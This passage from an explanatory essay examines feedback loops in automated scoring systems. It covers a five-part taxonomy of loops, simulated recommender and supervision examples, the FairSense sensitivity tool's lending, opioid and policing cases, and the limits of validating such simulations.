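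The Challenge is therefore a useful warning to officials who want to predict people's lives, but it is weak evidence about feedback from scores. None of its six outcomes was a repeated automated decision, and nobody changed an early event to see what followed.

### Five ways a decision can feed back

Forecasting the effects of a scoring system requires a model of how each decision changes the next. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by what the decision changes.

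| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes back for another decision | People with foreign accents stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Model | The data available for retraining | A hiring algorithm learns only about people the employer hired |
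| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

Several loops can operate at once and call for different remedies. If strict supervision leads an officer to record more missed appointments, a better recording rule could break that feature loop, but correcting the file won't bring back a job someone lost because of the supervision. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people change their behaviour to get a better decision, for example by training for an admissions test without becoming better students.

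The same type of feedback loop can make a predicted outcome more likely or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. A forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which makes death more likely, while a forecast of readmission may lead to follow-up care that prevents it.

Reinforcing feedback does not always make a system unstable either, even when the system is linear. The past-share rule, 0.2 + 0.5 × share, is linear and reinforcing, and it still settles at 40 percent. Pagan and colleagues also say that reinforcing feedback does not always cause instability, but their claim that it guarantees instability in linear systems is too strong.

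One simulated recommender had 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size. Users who did not get a recommendation left, and each replacement was more likely to come from the larger group. The group that was initially less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In another simulation, the recommender at first underestimated one group's interest, but the feature loop corrected the estimate as the recommender recorded more clicks. Feedback can therefore also remove a bias.

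### Simulating many possible futures

Once an analyst has estimated the links in a loop, they can simulate it over many rounds. If the supervision office's rules stayed the same, people assigned to strict supervision by the first coin toss would be 24 percentage points more likely to have it at the second assessment, 6 points at the third and about 1 point at the fourth. That first assignment would add 0.19 arrests per person over a lifetime, three-quarters of them in the first round. Supervising everyone strictly for ten rounds, compared with never doing so, would add 2.2 arrests per person, because the policy keeps doing harm for as long as the office applies it.

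Many of the parameters in such a model are uncertain. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding which of them matter most. The developer lists possible designs for the system and ways people might respond. For each combination, the tool simulates a series of decisions and random responses, called a trace. It keeps generating traces until the margin of error for the average result is below 5 percent of that average. A regression across all the combinations then estimates how much of the variation in long-term unfairness each parameter explains.

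| Case | Combinations | Traces | Parameter with the largest effect | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | Lending policy | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | 1,780 | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | 2,304 | Share of crime discovered outside hot spots | 69% |

The tool doesn't need to run every combination. For lending, a sample of 135 gave nearly the same ranking in 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

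A ranking also depends on the ranges that the developer tries. In the policing case, the developers varied the discovery rate outside hot spots from 0.2 to 0.5, but the rate inside them only from 0.8 to 1. The outside rate explained about 15 times as much of the variation as the inside rate, which explained only 5 percent. With equally wide ranges, the outside rate would explain roughly seven times as much as the inside rate.

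The measure of unfairness matters too. In the lending case, a policy that maximised the bank's profit scored as fairer than one designed to treat qualified applicants from both groups equally. But the tool measured how far the gap in approval rates rose above its starting value, so a policy that began with a large gap and kept it would get a perfect score.

### What a usable forecast looks like

Averages can completely hide the effect of feedback. In Laufer's urn model of risk scores, half of all labels are high on average at every feedback strength k, so a ranking based on that average would not reflect k. A useful forecast shows the spread of outcomes, how that spread changes with k, and how much outcomes depend on the first label.

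The next table does this for the ten assessments after a person's first, assuming everyone starts with a 50 percent chance of a high label. Each range covers about 90 percent of people.

| Feedback strength k | High labels in the next ten, after a high first label | High labels in the next ten, after a low first label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2 on average, range 3 to 8 | 4.8 on average, range 2 to 7 |
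| 1 | 6.7 on average, range 3 to 10 | 3.3 on average, range 0 to 7 |
| 10 | 9.2 on average, range 7 to 10 | 0.8 on average, range 0 to 3 |

A single predicted path would be misleading. At k = 1, the most likely result after a high first label is ten more high labels, but only one person in six gets that result. Measuring k would also help a court decide whether to review the first label carefully. In the table, the first label hardly matters if feedback is weak, but if feedback is strong, a careful review could prevent about eight later high labels.

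That last conclusion holds only if labels really cause later labels, which the records alone cannot establish.

### Do simulations only return their assumptions?

A common objection to simulation is that it can produce only what its designers put into it. One reply is that a simulation tool can answer "what if" questions without needing a perfectly accurate model of the world. A developer who is unsure how much a default lowers a credit score can try several values. If the result hardly changes, the uncertainty is unimportant. If it changes a lot, the developer knows that the size of the drop is worth measuring.

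Varying a simulation's parameters is a good way to handle uncertainty about their values, but it doesn't account for causes the simulation leaves out. In the policing simulation, patrols affect which crimes police discover but not how many crimes people commit. Jabri found that patrols deterred serious crime, and varying the discovery rates would not reveal that effect.

She and her colleagues did not test their simulations against real outcomes, which they say would be very difficult and ethically questionable. They instead point out that their results agree with earlier theoretical work on lending and policing. This agreement is weak support because they took parts of their models from that work.

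They also suggest comparing a model with new data after deployment. The supervision office could do this without another experiment, because it assigned the first round by coin toss. Its model predicts a 24-point gap in strict supervision at the second assessment and a 6-point gap at the third. If the gap at the third assessment were 20 points instead, something the model leaves out would be prolonging the effect of the first decision, and the office could no longer rely on its forecast that the effect will fade.
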